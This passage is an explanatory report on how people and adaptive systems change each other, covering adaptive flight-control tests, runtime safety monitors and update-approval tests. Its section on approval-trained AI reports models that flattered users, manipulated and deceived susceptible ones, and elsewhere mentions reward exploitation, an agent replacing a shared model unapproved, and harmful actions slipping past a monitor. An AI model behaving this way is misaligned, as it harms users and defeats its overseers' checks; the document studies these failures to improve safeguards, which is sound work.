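where Y_p describes the pilot, Y_c the aircraft, ω_c the combined gain and τ the delay in the pilot's nerves and muscles. The 1/s means that the error shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. This description holds only for a middle range of frequencies, but it has a striking implication. If the aircraft changes, as MathWorks' *Crossover Pilot Model* puts it, the pilot's part changes correspondingly.

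How a pilot must fly an aircraft depends on how it responds to the stick. According to *Approaches to Pilot Modeling*, flying is generally easiest when the stick sets a rate of rotation, because the pilot can respond in proportion to the error. If the stick sets an acceleration instead, the pilot must also respond to how the error is changing. In *Modeling Pilot Control Behavior with Sudden Changes in Vehicle Dynamics*, Hess represents a pilot's adjustment to a sudden change by varying only two gains in each control loop.

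The delay limits how high the combined gain can go. In McRuer's model, the loop becomes unstable when the loop gain ω_c multiplied by the delay τ exceeds π/2. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the limit is about 7.9 per second, so a gain of 4 would be well within it and a gain of 8 would produce a growing oscillation. Engineers call an oscillation sustained by the pilot's own corrections a pilot-induced oscillation. The pilot may be reacting normally to an aircraft that has changed, although the name suggests pilot error.

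### Three adaptive controllers on an F/A-18

After asking researchers for ideas in 2009, NASA tested three adaptive controllers on a modified F/A-18 fighter. Each one added corrections to the same fixed controller. Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues, in *Handling Qualities Evaluations of Low Complexity Model Reference Adaptive Controllers*, describe designs of increasing complexity:

- The simplest had effectively one adjustable parameter for pitch and one for roll.
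- The next had the same parameters but a more cautious update rule, which damped their movement and slowed learning while the aircraft was rotating quickly.
- The most complex also had a parameter in each axis to cancel outside disturbances.

Software simulated the failures, and the pilot could return to the aircraft's normal controls at any time. In each test, the pilot moved quickly into position behind another aircraft and then tried to stay there. Pilots scored the handling on the Cooper–Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Scores of 1 to 3 mean the handling needs no improvement. A companion paper by Schaefer, Hanson and colleagues, *Handling Qualities of Model Reference Adaptive Controllers with Varying Complexity*, reported on two of the failures.

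| Simulated failure | Pilots | Ratings compared with the fixed controller |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resistance to pitching cut by 80% | 2 | Better when moving into position, little or no better when holding it |
| Resistance to rolling cut by 117%, so that a roll speeds itself up | 2 | Better when moving into position, mixed when holding it |
| Roll commands also cause pitching | 3 | The same or better; the most complex design matched the undamaged aircraft when holding position |
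| Left half of the horizontal tail frozen | 2 | No better when moving into position; a slight gain for one pilot, with the simplest design, when holding it |

The third failure shows mutual adaptation working well. Each roll command also made the aircraft pitch, and pilots had to push or pull the stick to cancel this. With the most complex controller, one pilot needed about half as much correction, and the other two showed the same trend. The simpler designs had no parameter suited to the fault. Their pitch parameter moved one way when the pilot rolled the aircraft and back again when the pilot pitched it, so its value depended on what the pilot had just done.

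The most complex controller also made an undamaged aircraft worse to fly. The one pilot who tried all the designs on the undamaged aircraft rated this one 5 for moving into position. The new pitch parameter oscillated during the manoeuvre and changed how strongly the aircraft responded to the stick, so the pilot could not predict the response. A mild pilot-induced oscillation followed. It died out when he eased off his corrections, which in effect lowered his share of the loop gain.

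The worst case combined the middle design with the roll failure. The test aircraft had flown into the swirling air behind the other aircraft's wingtip, which pushed it steadily to one side. The controller's roll parameter was at the right value to cancel the failure, but its update rule multiplied the roll error by the roll rate, and the push had added a constant to the error. When the aircraft rolled one way, the parameter moved towards zero, which brought the failure back. About two seconds later, the parameter had reached the opposite of the correct value, which doubled the failure's effect, and a severe roll oscillation began.

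Hanson and colleagues suggest filtering out such steady errors before the controller learns from them, a method that had already worked for pitch. They let the pilot repeat the task and published the rating from the second attempt. The pilot may have flown more gently after the first, so the ratings probably understate the danger of that design.

The engineers' usual measure of performance, the difference between the aircraft's motion and the desired motion, often did not reveal these problems. With the pitch failure, the middle design brought one pilot's error back to the level of a healthy aircraft, yet he rated the handling 5, compared with 2 for the healthy aircraft. With the frozen tail, the most complex design greatly reduced one pilot's error in both axes, but he rated it no better than the fixed controller. An aircraft can follow commands accurately because the pilot is working hard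 or flying cautiously. Schaefer and colleagues also recorded how the pilots moved the stick, because "the pilot is also an adaptive controller". Hanson, Schaefer and colleagues later proposed measures of pilot workload and a scale for the nuisance that adaptation can cause, in *Complexity and Pilot Workload Metrics for the Evaluation of Adaptive Flight Controls* (2014).

Adaptation made the aircraft easier to fly in most of the simulated failures. But only two or three pilots rated each failure, so one pilot's technique could determine a result.

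### The F-15 and its neural network

NASA had met the same problem in 2006 with a modified F-15, whose neural networks adjusted the flight controls. Engineers froze the left half of the horizontal tail, so pulling the stick back caused more roll than pitch. The table gives two pilots' scores for holding position in close formation, as reported in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007). "Trim" is the angle that balances the aircraft in steady flight.

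| Tail frozen at | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trim | A | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 |
| Trim | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees from trim | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

The first row shows a pilot adapting. Pilot A found the failure alarming at first, but gave it a satisfactory score on a later flight without the network. The pilots had learned, without noticing, to move the stick diagonally so that the aircraft would only pitch. If engineers had compared the first flight with a later one that used the network, they would have credited the network with the pilot's learning. To avoid this, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues suggest in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control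 System* using guest pilots who have never flown the failure.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes think the diagonal movements could also have affected how the network set its weights, because they made the aircraft pitch and roll together. In a slide on the project, Bosworth noted an "interesting interaction between pilot adaptation and system adaptation".

The two scores of 7 came from flights in which Pilot B got into a roll oscillation. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the recorded weights into a mathematical model of the aircraft and changed them one at a time. One weight, which fed the aircraft's roll into its pitch control, reduced unwanted pitching as intended but also made the aircraft respond oddly in roll. A larger value for a second weight would have corrected this, but that weight barely changed. Its input passed through a dead zone, a remedy for parameter drift, and the roll errors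 were too small to get through, even during the oscillation.

The network did better when engineers made the F-15 less stable in pitch instead of freezing the tail. It restored Pilot A's formation-flying scores to those of the undamaged aircraft. It also improved Pilot B's score for holding position from 4 to 2, though his score for moving into position worsened from 3 to 4. Bomben and colleagues concluded that pilots cope with a frozen tail better than the team had expected. Preventing oscillation might therefore matter more for a safe return than removing every unwanted motion.

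In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues tested a redesigned network. Some inputs to the original network rose and fell with the error it was learning from, which pushed its weights towards ever higher gains. A delay of about 0.05 seconds between the network and the flight computer made this worse. The team removed those inputs, shrank the dead zones, made unneeded weights decay and slowed learning during sharp manoeuvres. With the tail frozen at trim, the average score for holding position was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original network and 3 with the new one. The team cautions that a definitive rating would need more data.

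Slowing the machine's learning when the pilot is most active fits the worked example, but the F/A-18 flights exposed a weakness. A rule that learns slowly while the aircraft rotates quickly does most of its learning when the rotation is close to zero. In the middle F/A-18 design, this made the parameters jump as the pilot's commands crossed the centre, and one pilot found the aircraft harder work to fly as a result.

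### Systems that adapt to approval

Some AI systems adapt towards their users' approval, whereas flight controllers adapt towards a fixed description of a good response. People can approve of things that are bad for them, so the user and the system can reinforce each other's errors even when they aren't working against each other.

OpenAI described one such case in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

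In May, OpenAI published an explanation saying that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. The model had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for flattery and released the update. The explanation is plausible, but it includes no separate measurements of each change's effect, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed.

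Training on user approval can be enough to teach a model to manipulate users. In a controlled experiment in 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained small language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive them. One model encouraged a simulated user who was recovering from drug addiction to take methamphetamine to get through the week, and others claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of the users were susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

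That selectivity makes the harm hard to find. If 2% of users are susceptible and a model manipulates all of them and nobody else, a reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98⁵⁰). The reviewer would need to read about 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one case. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reliably detect the behaviour either. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter the training data, sometimes helped but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The experiment used language models as users and made some of them easy to manipulate, so it does not show how often this happens with people.

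A system can also adapt to one person without retraining, by storing information about them. In 2025 Shomik Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people and tested how several models responded with and without that background. The models tended to agree with the user more when they had it. A short profile of the user, like those a memory feature stores, had the largest effect, including a reported 45% increase for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable even with invented conversations unrelated to the user, so part of the effect may come from the length of the input alone. The models echoed a person's political outlook more only when they could infer it.

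*PersistBench*, a 2026 benchmark, gave 18 models stored memories that could lead them to endorse a user's existing bias. The median model failed in 97% of these cases. The cases were designed to provoke this failure, so the figure is weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary conversations, but it suggests that most models have no dependable defence.

Users also change. In experiments with more than 1,600 people, Myra Cheng and colleagues found that those who discussed a personal conflict with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the flattering answers more highly and were more willing to use the model again. A company that trained a model on those ratings would be rewarding the flattery that had distorted its users' judgement. Each of these studies measured only part of this feedback loop, so we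 don't yet know how much a person and a model would change each other over a year.

### When personal adaptation helps

Developers still have good reasons to adapt a system to its user. A chatbot that remembers a user's allergy can give safer advice than one that doesn't. In the drone experiment described earlier, help timed to each operator's limits worked better than help timed to the group's average.

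In education, a 2016 review by James Kulik and J. D. Fletcher covered 50 controlled evaluations of tutoring programs that respond to each student's work. The typical program raised test scores by 0.66 standard deviations over conventional teaching, enough to move an average student to about the 75th percentile. The gains were much smaller on standardised tests than on locally written ones, and adaptation was not the only difference between the programs and ordinary lessons. Still, the evaluations measured learning rather than whether students liked the program. Users' approval is a reasonable guide to tone or layout, which they can judge best, but a poor guide to whether an answer is true.

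The clearest evidence about a person and a device adapting to each other comes from powered ankle supports, which help people walk. In 2021 Katherine Poggensee and Steven Collins measured how much energy people used while they learned to walk with these devices. Compared with walking with the device switched off, a standard setting saved 10% of the energy before training and 31% after it. Tuning the device to each person raised the saving to 39%, so the wearer's learning contributed more than the tuning did. People whose device varied moderately during training became expert in half the time of those whose device varied little, but those whose device varied the most never became as skilled.

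## Can a system's actions be held within limits whatever it has learned?

Engineers can enforce limits on a machine without knowing what it has learned, provided that they can measure those limits and the machine has a dependable way to stop or recover. In an approach called run-time assurance, they add a separate, simpler system that checks each action during operation and replaces any that would lead to a breach. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verifying such a system gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the work when that controller changes. This is because the safety evidence concerns only the parts that do not learn.

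### A fallback controller and a switch

Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi developed the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, for upgrading software on working equipment (*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, 1995). Critical systems often ran the same program on three computers and used the majority's output. If engineers upgraded only one computer, the other two outvoted it whenever its output differed, even if the new program was better. Upgrading two meant that a bug in the new program could produce a faulty majority output.

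Simplex avoids this by checking the state of the equipment instead of comparing outputs. It has four parts:

- The main controller does the work. It can be adaptive, and nobody has to verify it fully.
- The monitor tracks the state of the machine and what the main controller is asking for.
- The fallback controller is simple enough for engineers to verify. It has to keep the machine safe but need not do the job well.
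- The switching rule determines which controller acts.

Sha and colleagues also required the main controller to communicate with the outside only through a trusted "safety unit". They suggested giving that unit priority on the processor, so that a runaway program could not use up the unit's computing time.

Sha and colleagues demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a rod that a computer keeps upright. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it was running and insert any bugs they liked. The researchers report that these changes could improve the control but not degrade it. They published no figures, but the demonstration tested the main claim because the fallback controller had no advance information about the bugs.

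In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby argues for using Simplex with adaptive flight control. An ordinary flight controller may need up to 30 sets of gains for different speeds, altitudes and weights, and engineers have to certify each one. With Simplex, they could certify a few crude but safe controllers and let an adaptive controller fly the aircraft efficiently within the limits those controllers can protect. The monitor would track a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity used in stability proofs, and a certified controller would take over when the function reached a set value.

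Rushby is much less hopeful about damaged aircraft. A certified controller designed for an intact aircraft might be no use after damage, so the system would have to turn off this protection and let the adaptive controller fly without it. He thinks that nobody could certify an automatic switch to do this and that pilots would never use a manual one. He therefore supports using Simplex to save fuel and design effort, but not to rescue damaged aircraft.

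The standards body ASTM International adopted the same structure for unmanned aircraft in its standard F3269, first published in 2017 and revised in 2021. The standard allows several fallbacks, such as avoiding the ground, avoiding other aircraft and staying out of a no-fly zone. An aircraft may need two at once, for example when a climb away from the ground could lead into another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues describe the choice between fallbacks as an open research problem. One approach is to combine them in a single system that looks for a manoeuvre satisfying every limit.

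### Switching while recovery is still possible

A fallback controller that takes over only when the system reaches a safety limit acts too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything yet, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The recoverable set contains every state from which the fallback can keep the machine within its limits from then on. For a vehicle approaching a line it must not cross, a state is recoverable if

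v² / (2a) ≤ h

where v is the speed, a is the braking the vehicle can achieve, and h is the distance to the line. Suppose that a is 2 metres per second squared. (The figures for this vehicle are invented throughout.) At 3 metres per second it needs 2.25 metres to stop, so at a distance of 2 metres it is still within its limit but can no longer stay there. If the monitor and brakes together take half a second to respond, the vehicle travels another 1.5 metres first, and the switch has to come at 3.75 metres.

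Engineers can calculate the recoverable set before release. Yang, Islam and colleagues do this with barrier certificates, which are proofs similar to Lyapunov functions. For complicated machines, the calculation may be infeasible, or it may underestimate the set so much that the fallback takes over too often.

The alternative is to simulate the fallback during operation. At each check, the monitor predicts what would happen if the fallback took over. The predicted behaviour has to stay within the limits and end in a state engineers know is safe, such as a stationary car or an aircraft circling in clear airspace. This is usually easier to compute, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that errors matter more the further ahead the simulation has to run.

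Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show that runtime checks can even replace advance verification of the fallback controller. The machine keeps the last recovery plan that passed the checks and can use it if a new plan fails. Safety then depends on the checking software and its model of the machine.

A recovery may also have to finish by a deadline. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, note that existing methods for designing fallbacks do not account for this.

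### Changing a request as little as possible

Switching controllers can be abrupt. If the machine hovers near the edge of the recoverable set, control may also pass rapidly back and forth, which can wear out its moving parts. A control barrier function allows a smoother correction. It is a quantity h that is positive inside the limits and zero at the boundary. A filter then requires

h' ≥ −αh

where h' is the rate of change of h, and α is a positive number that sets how quickly the system may approach the boundary. The permitted rate shrinks along with h, so h can get ever closer to zero but never pass it.

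Suppose a learning controller drives the same vehicle towards a wall, and h is its distance from a line in front of the wall. At speed u the distance shrinks at rate u, so h' = −u. With α set to 0.5 per second, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.5h

When the vehicle is 2 metres from the line, the learner outputs a speed of 3 metres per second. The filter reduces this to 1, but would leave an output of 0.8 unchanged. If the learner's output always exceeds the limit, the vehicle keeps slowing and is 27 centimetres from the line four seconds later. The filter's condition does not include the learner's parameters, so the limit holds whatever they are.

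The guarantee depends on the equation for h' being correct. Suppose an unmodelled slope adds 0.2 metres per second to the vehicle's forward speed. The real rate is then h' = −u − 0.2, and the filter allows h to fall towards −0.4. This means the vehicle can cross the line by up to 0.4 metres before the filter's reverse commands cancel the slope's effect.

Subtracting the largest expected push from the permitted speed restores the guarantee:

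u ≤ 0.5h − 0.2

Because of the extra caution, the vehicle now stops 0.4 metres short of the line even when nothing pushes it. If the push is 0.3 metres per second, the vehicle can still cross the line by up to 0.2 metres.

The example also assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. The filter requires it to brake at 0.5u, so a vehicle that can brake at no more than 2 metres per second squared can comply only at speeds of up to 4 metres per second. At higher speeds, h would have to be based on stopping distance. The filter must also run often enough. If it set the speed to 1 metre per second when the vehicle was 2 metres from the line and did not run again for three seconds, the vehicle would cross the line by a metre.

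When a machine has several controls, software solves a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted action closest to the one requested. This takes more computing power than a switch. If two limits conflict, there may be no permitted action, so the machine still needs a fallback.

### Shields for discrete actions

For systems that choose from a list of actions instead of setting a speed, the corresponding filter is called a shield. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) mentions two kinds. A preemptive shield offers the learner only safe actions, and a post-posed shield checks the learner's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe.

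To build a shield, engineers list all the states within the limits, then delete any state where every available action could lead outside the list. They repeat the deletion step until no more states qualify for deletion. The remaining states form the recoverable set, and the shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the system in it.

Suppose a learner controls the valve of a water tank that must always hold between 1 and 10 litres. (This example is invented.) Users draw up to 1 litre a minute. Each time the valve opens, it stays open for three minutes and adds 2 litres a minute. With the level measured in whole litres, the shield has these rules for a closed valve:

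- At 1 litre, open it, because users might otherwise take the last litre.
- At 2 to 4 litres, allow either choice.
- At 5 litres or more, keep it closed, because three minutes of filling could bring the level to 11.

A shield that checked only one minute ahead would allow the valve to open when the level was 5 litres, since the level would be at most 7 litres a minute later.

The method works for any learner, but the number of states grows quickly with the number of measurements. Ten measurements with ten possible values each give ten billion states. Developers therefore tend to build shields for simplified descriptions of a system, and the guarantee holds only to the extent that the description matches the system. They should also tell the learner when the shield has replaced its choice. Otherwise, the update rule attributes the result of the safe action to the unsafe action the learner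 chose, and the learner may keep choosing it.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

In the system with the longest service record, the untrusted controller is a human pilot. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would take in a recovery manoeuvre and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the path comes within a safety margin of the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

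In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor had called three times for him to recover when the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over and pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

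The US Air Force began fitting the system in September 2014, and Air Force Magazine reported that it saved two pilots within four months. Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that it has saved 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives totals of 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force had lost 24 people in 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, according to DefenceTalk.

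The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98% of the deaths from these accidents. Confirming that figure would require counting the equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway, as well as the saves. But the saves are much stronger evidence than a simulation, and they show that a monitor and a simple fallback can work for years around a controller that nobody can verify.

This is partly because the designers ranked collision prevention third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. The system does not act during landing or refuelling, or when a subsystem it relies on has failed. Pilots can override it or switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots turn it off.

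In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, to find out how late an automatic recovery system could act. From the results, they chose a threshold of 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid a crash. An automatic recovery later than that would not annoy an alert pilot, who would already have pulled up.

Auto GCAS cannot prevent a crash if it does not receive the data it needs. In January 2026, a Taiwanese F-16V without the system crashed into the sea. According to Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026), the air force said that a computer failure might have caused the crash. In NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026), a former F-16 instructor warned against blaming the crash on the lack of Auto GCAS, because the system cannot work if the mission computer that supplies its data has failed. Taiwan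 still plans to install it on all its F-16Vs by the end of 2028.

### Tests with learned controllers

There is less evidence for run-time assurance around learned controllers. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, describes a monitor built for a neural network that guides a taxiing aircraft along a runway. The network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from camera images. If the monitor detects a fault, the system is designed to switch to a simpler way of estimating position, or stop the aircraft and call a remote operator.

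Flight simulator tests measured how far the aircraft strayed from the centre line. Almost every run broke the limit when it was set at 30 feet, and about half did at 40 feet. A wider limit would have allowed every run but might have let the aircraft leave the runway. Runs that began to the left of the line went much better than those that began to the right, which revealed a weakness in the network, its camera or the steering.

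One of the monitor's rules raises an alarm when a heading error of more than 10 degrees lasts about ten seconds. The delay prevents alarms over brief errors, but it leaves the aircraft much less room to recover. At an assumed 5 metres per second, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course drifts about 28 feet sideways in that time. The network also did not change during operation. He and colleagues note that if a network does adapt during operation, monitoring its internal values also becomes important.

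Learned controllers have also flown real aircraft. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an AI-controlled X-62, a modified F-16, used infrared data to guide itself into position against another jet. In earlier dogfight tests with the same aircraft, in 2022 and 2023, engineers revised the software repeatedly between flights. A pilot on board could disable the AI but, according to the US defence research agency DARPA, never needed to during the dogfights. That is a good sign for the AI, but it also means the dogfights did not test the pilot as a fallback.

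### What the guarantee assumes

Baheri and colleagues state the central assumption that the vehicle stays safe if the monitor detects every violation before it happens and the fallback then avoids it. Their own proposal for drones uses tables calculated before the flight to predict the aircraft's possible positions, typically 5 to 20 seconds ahead. It leaves out intruding aircraft whose movements nobody can predict or control.

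The sensors also have to be accurate. If the vehicle in the earlier example overestimates its distance from the line by half a metre, it can cross the line by up to half a metre even when the filter follows its rule exactly.

Damage can both invalidate the model and weaken the fallback. Suppose the vehicle's brakes lose half their force and the monitor does not detect this. Ignoring response time, at 3 metres per second the monitor still switches to the fallback 2.25 metres from the line, but the vehicle now needs 4.5 metres to stop. It crosses the line at about 2.1 metres per second. Engineers can design a fallback for weak brakes, but this shrinks the recoverable set, so the vehicle has to drive more slowly even when its brakes are undamaged. Rushby thinks it is almost impossible to write down useful assumptions about damage to an aircraft, since any part of any surface might be missing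 or flapping.

What the main controller has learned still matters, because it affects how often the fallback is needed. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fallback fails once in every 1,000 uses. If the main controller triggers it once every 100 hours, the system breaches its limits about once every 100,000 hours. If later learning makes the controller trigger it every hour, breaches come about every 1,000 hours. A rise in interventions is therefore a warning even when every one of them succeeds. Hobbs and colleagues present run-time assurance as extra protection, not as a substitute for confidence in the main controller.

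### How much survives for language-model agents?

Run-time assurance carries over best to limits on what an agent may do with its tools. For the refund agent described earlier, a shield could check each refund against the order database and block any that broke the shop's policy, whatever the agent's memory contained. It would also have to keep a running total, because 500 permitted refunds of $40 add up to $20,000.

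The agent must be unable to alter the shield, as with the safety unit in Simplex. A rule against unapproved deployments, enforced this way, would have stopped Irregular's maintenance agent from replacing the shared model, even if nobody had predicted that it would try.

An agent can still be useful under such limits. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich built CaMeL, a system in which ordinary code tracks where an agent's data came from and checks each tool call against a policy. The agent completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% without the protection. CaMeL defends against hostile instructions hidden in data, not against bad lessons in the agent's memory, but a check on a tool call works the same way whatever led the agent to make the call.

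Many other limits are hard to express as a rule. For example, nobody can measure whether advice is manipulative the way a sensor measures distance. Zheng and colleagues, writing about vehicles and robots that use large models, acknowledge that monitors cannot check some properties because these properties depend on hidden states or future behaviour, or take too long to evaluate. They propose letting a shield correct small violations and a verified controller take over after serious ones. Calculating a recoverable set requires a model of the consequences of actions, such as the physics that predicts where a car will stop. For a general-purpose agent there may be no such model, since no equation predicts what people will do with an email.

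Checks on single actions can also miss conflicts between agents. Belter and Głąbowski (2026), in *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops*, describe telephone networks in which one controller uses more resources to speed up traffic while another cuts resources to save energy. Each decision is reasonable alone. A decision that passed a check may also become unsafe after another controller changes the network. Belter and Głąbowski propose recording the assumptions behind each approval and rechecking them when conditions change, but they have not yet tested this.

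An agent may also have no safe default action to fall back on. A car can usually stop safely, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records may leave both copies unusable, and a medical chatbot that stops answering may leave someone without help in an emergency. Developers can sometimes create a safe default by making each step reversible or by holding actions until a person approves them, but a message cannot be reversed once someone has read it.

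An exact rule on tool calls holds whatever an agent has learned. Where no such rule exists, developers can use another language model as the monitor, but its judgements are not proofs. Suppose it catches 95% of the harmful actions in a test. That rate applies only to agents that behave like those in the test. An agent that learns from success will remember the harmful actions that got through and repeat them, so the rate may fall as the agent gains experience, even if the monitor never changes. Cursor's Composer learned in a similar way to exploit gaps in its reward.

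## How can a harmful update be stopped, noticed or undone?

Filtering a system's actions can block the harm from a bad update, but the update stays in the system and may do damage in cases the filter's rules don't cover. Developers can also test an update before it takes effect, check the system for harm afterwards, and remove the update if it turns out badly. These steps are easier for a hospital model that changes once a month than for an agent that saves notes all day.

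### Testing an update before release

A developer could screen updates with a non-inferiority test, which drug researchers use for treatments that are cheaper or gentler than existing ones but may not work better. The developer would choose a margin, which is the largest loss of accuracy they would tolerate, and accept an update only if the data rule out a bigger loss. Requiring every update to be clearly better than the current version is often too strict, since a version that runs faster or works with a new scanner may be worth having even if it is no more accurate.

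Suppose a model is right 95% of the time and the margin is one percentage point. (The figures in this example are invented.) The developer runs the old and new versions on the same n cases and calculates

lowest plausible difference = d − 1.645 × √(q/n)

where d is the new version's accuracy minus the old one's, q is the share of cases that only one of them gets right, and 1.645 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Say that d is −0.2 points and q is 3%. With 500 cases the lowest plausible difference is about −1.5 points, so the new version fails. With 10,000 cases it is −0.5 points, and the same version passes.

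A version that passes its test may still be slightly worse than the last, and these losses can add up. If the test allows each version to lose up to one percentage point of accuracy, then even if every test works correctly, ten updates can take accuracy from 95% to 85%, which triples the number of errors.

Drug researchers call this bio-creep. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, using medical models that manufacturers update automatically under rules agreed in advance. They judged each model by its sensitivity (the share of ill patients it identifies) and its specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). To be approved, an update had to be better on at least one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on either.

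In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update met the standard, but every two consecutive updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. In another simulation, the proposals improved for a while and then alternately worsened and improved. The table shows the average sensitivity of the final model under four rules.

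| Rule for accepting an update | Proposals that slowly worsen | Proposals that improve, then fluctuate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never accept one | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare it with the last accepted version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare it with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare it with every accepted version, and limit total errors | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each update with the last accepted version let the model get gradually worse. Comparing it with the original prevented this, but did badly when the original was weak, because an update could be much worse than the version it replaced and still beat the original. Only the last rule did well in both simulations.

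Tests can wrongly approve harmful updates, and the chance of this happening at least once grows as more harmful updates are tested. If each test wrongly accepts 5% of harmful updates, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 independent harmful updates will be approved (1 − 0.95²⁰). Feng and colleagues therefore set an error budget of no more than 0.2 bad approvals on average in any 15 rounds. If the developer proposes one update per round and divides the budget equally, each test may wrongly accept only about 1.3% of harmful updates.

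A variant of the rule restores part of the budget whenever a new version proves better than the previous benchmark. Updates that are merely acceptable restore none of it, because a manufacturer could otherwise gain budget by alternating between two similar models.

The stricter tests delay good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, specificity averaged 79.0% over the run when every update was accepted without a test, 77.0% when each update only had to match the last version, 75.3% with the error budget and 75.7% with the variant. The lower specificity seems acceptable in a medical device because the stricter tests prevent creep.

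The simulations mostly assumed that patients did not change. When the models' ranking kept changing, so that an update could be better one month and worse the next, the error budget failed badly. The final model's sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for a model that was never updated. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that rankings are fairly stable before using their rules. They also suggest that experts review the model thoroughly every couple of years, because automatic rules cannot control errors indefinitely without rejecting too many good updates.

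### Learning only when the evidence is strong enough

A learning algorithm can include a similar test in its own training. Philip Thomas and colleagues developed a framework, published in its final form in 2019, in which the user specifies behaviour that the algorithm must avoid. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017), an earlier version of the work, writes the requirement as

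Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

where D is the data, a(D) is the model that the algorithm produces from them, and g measures the unwanted behaviour, with any value above zero counting as a breach. The user also chooses δ, the highest acceptable probability of a breach.

Algorithms of this type are called Seldonian. They typically train a candidate model on part of the data and use the rest to calculate a cautious estimate of g. If the estimate is above zero, they return no new model, and an adaptive system would keep its current one.

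Suppose a model may miss at most 5% of dangerous cases, δ is 5%, and a candidate misses 2% of the reserved ones. A simple cautious estimate, based on Hoeffding's inequality, adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate, where n is the number of reserved cases. With 1,000 cases the estimate is 5.9%, so the algorithm rejects the candidate. With 2,000 it is 4.7%, so the algorithm accepts it. More precise formulas need fewer cases.

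The guarantee covers one update, so a system that keeps updating has to divide δ among its updates, much as Feng and colleagues divided their error budget. It also needs fresh test data, because testing enough candidates on the same reserved cases will eventually let one pass by luck. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* acknowledges that the framework cannot prevent harm the user never thought of. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify its own models but cannot regulate a model that another company's algorithm has already trained.

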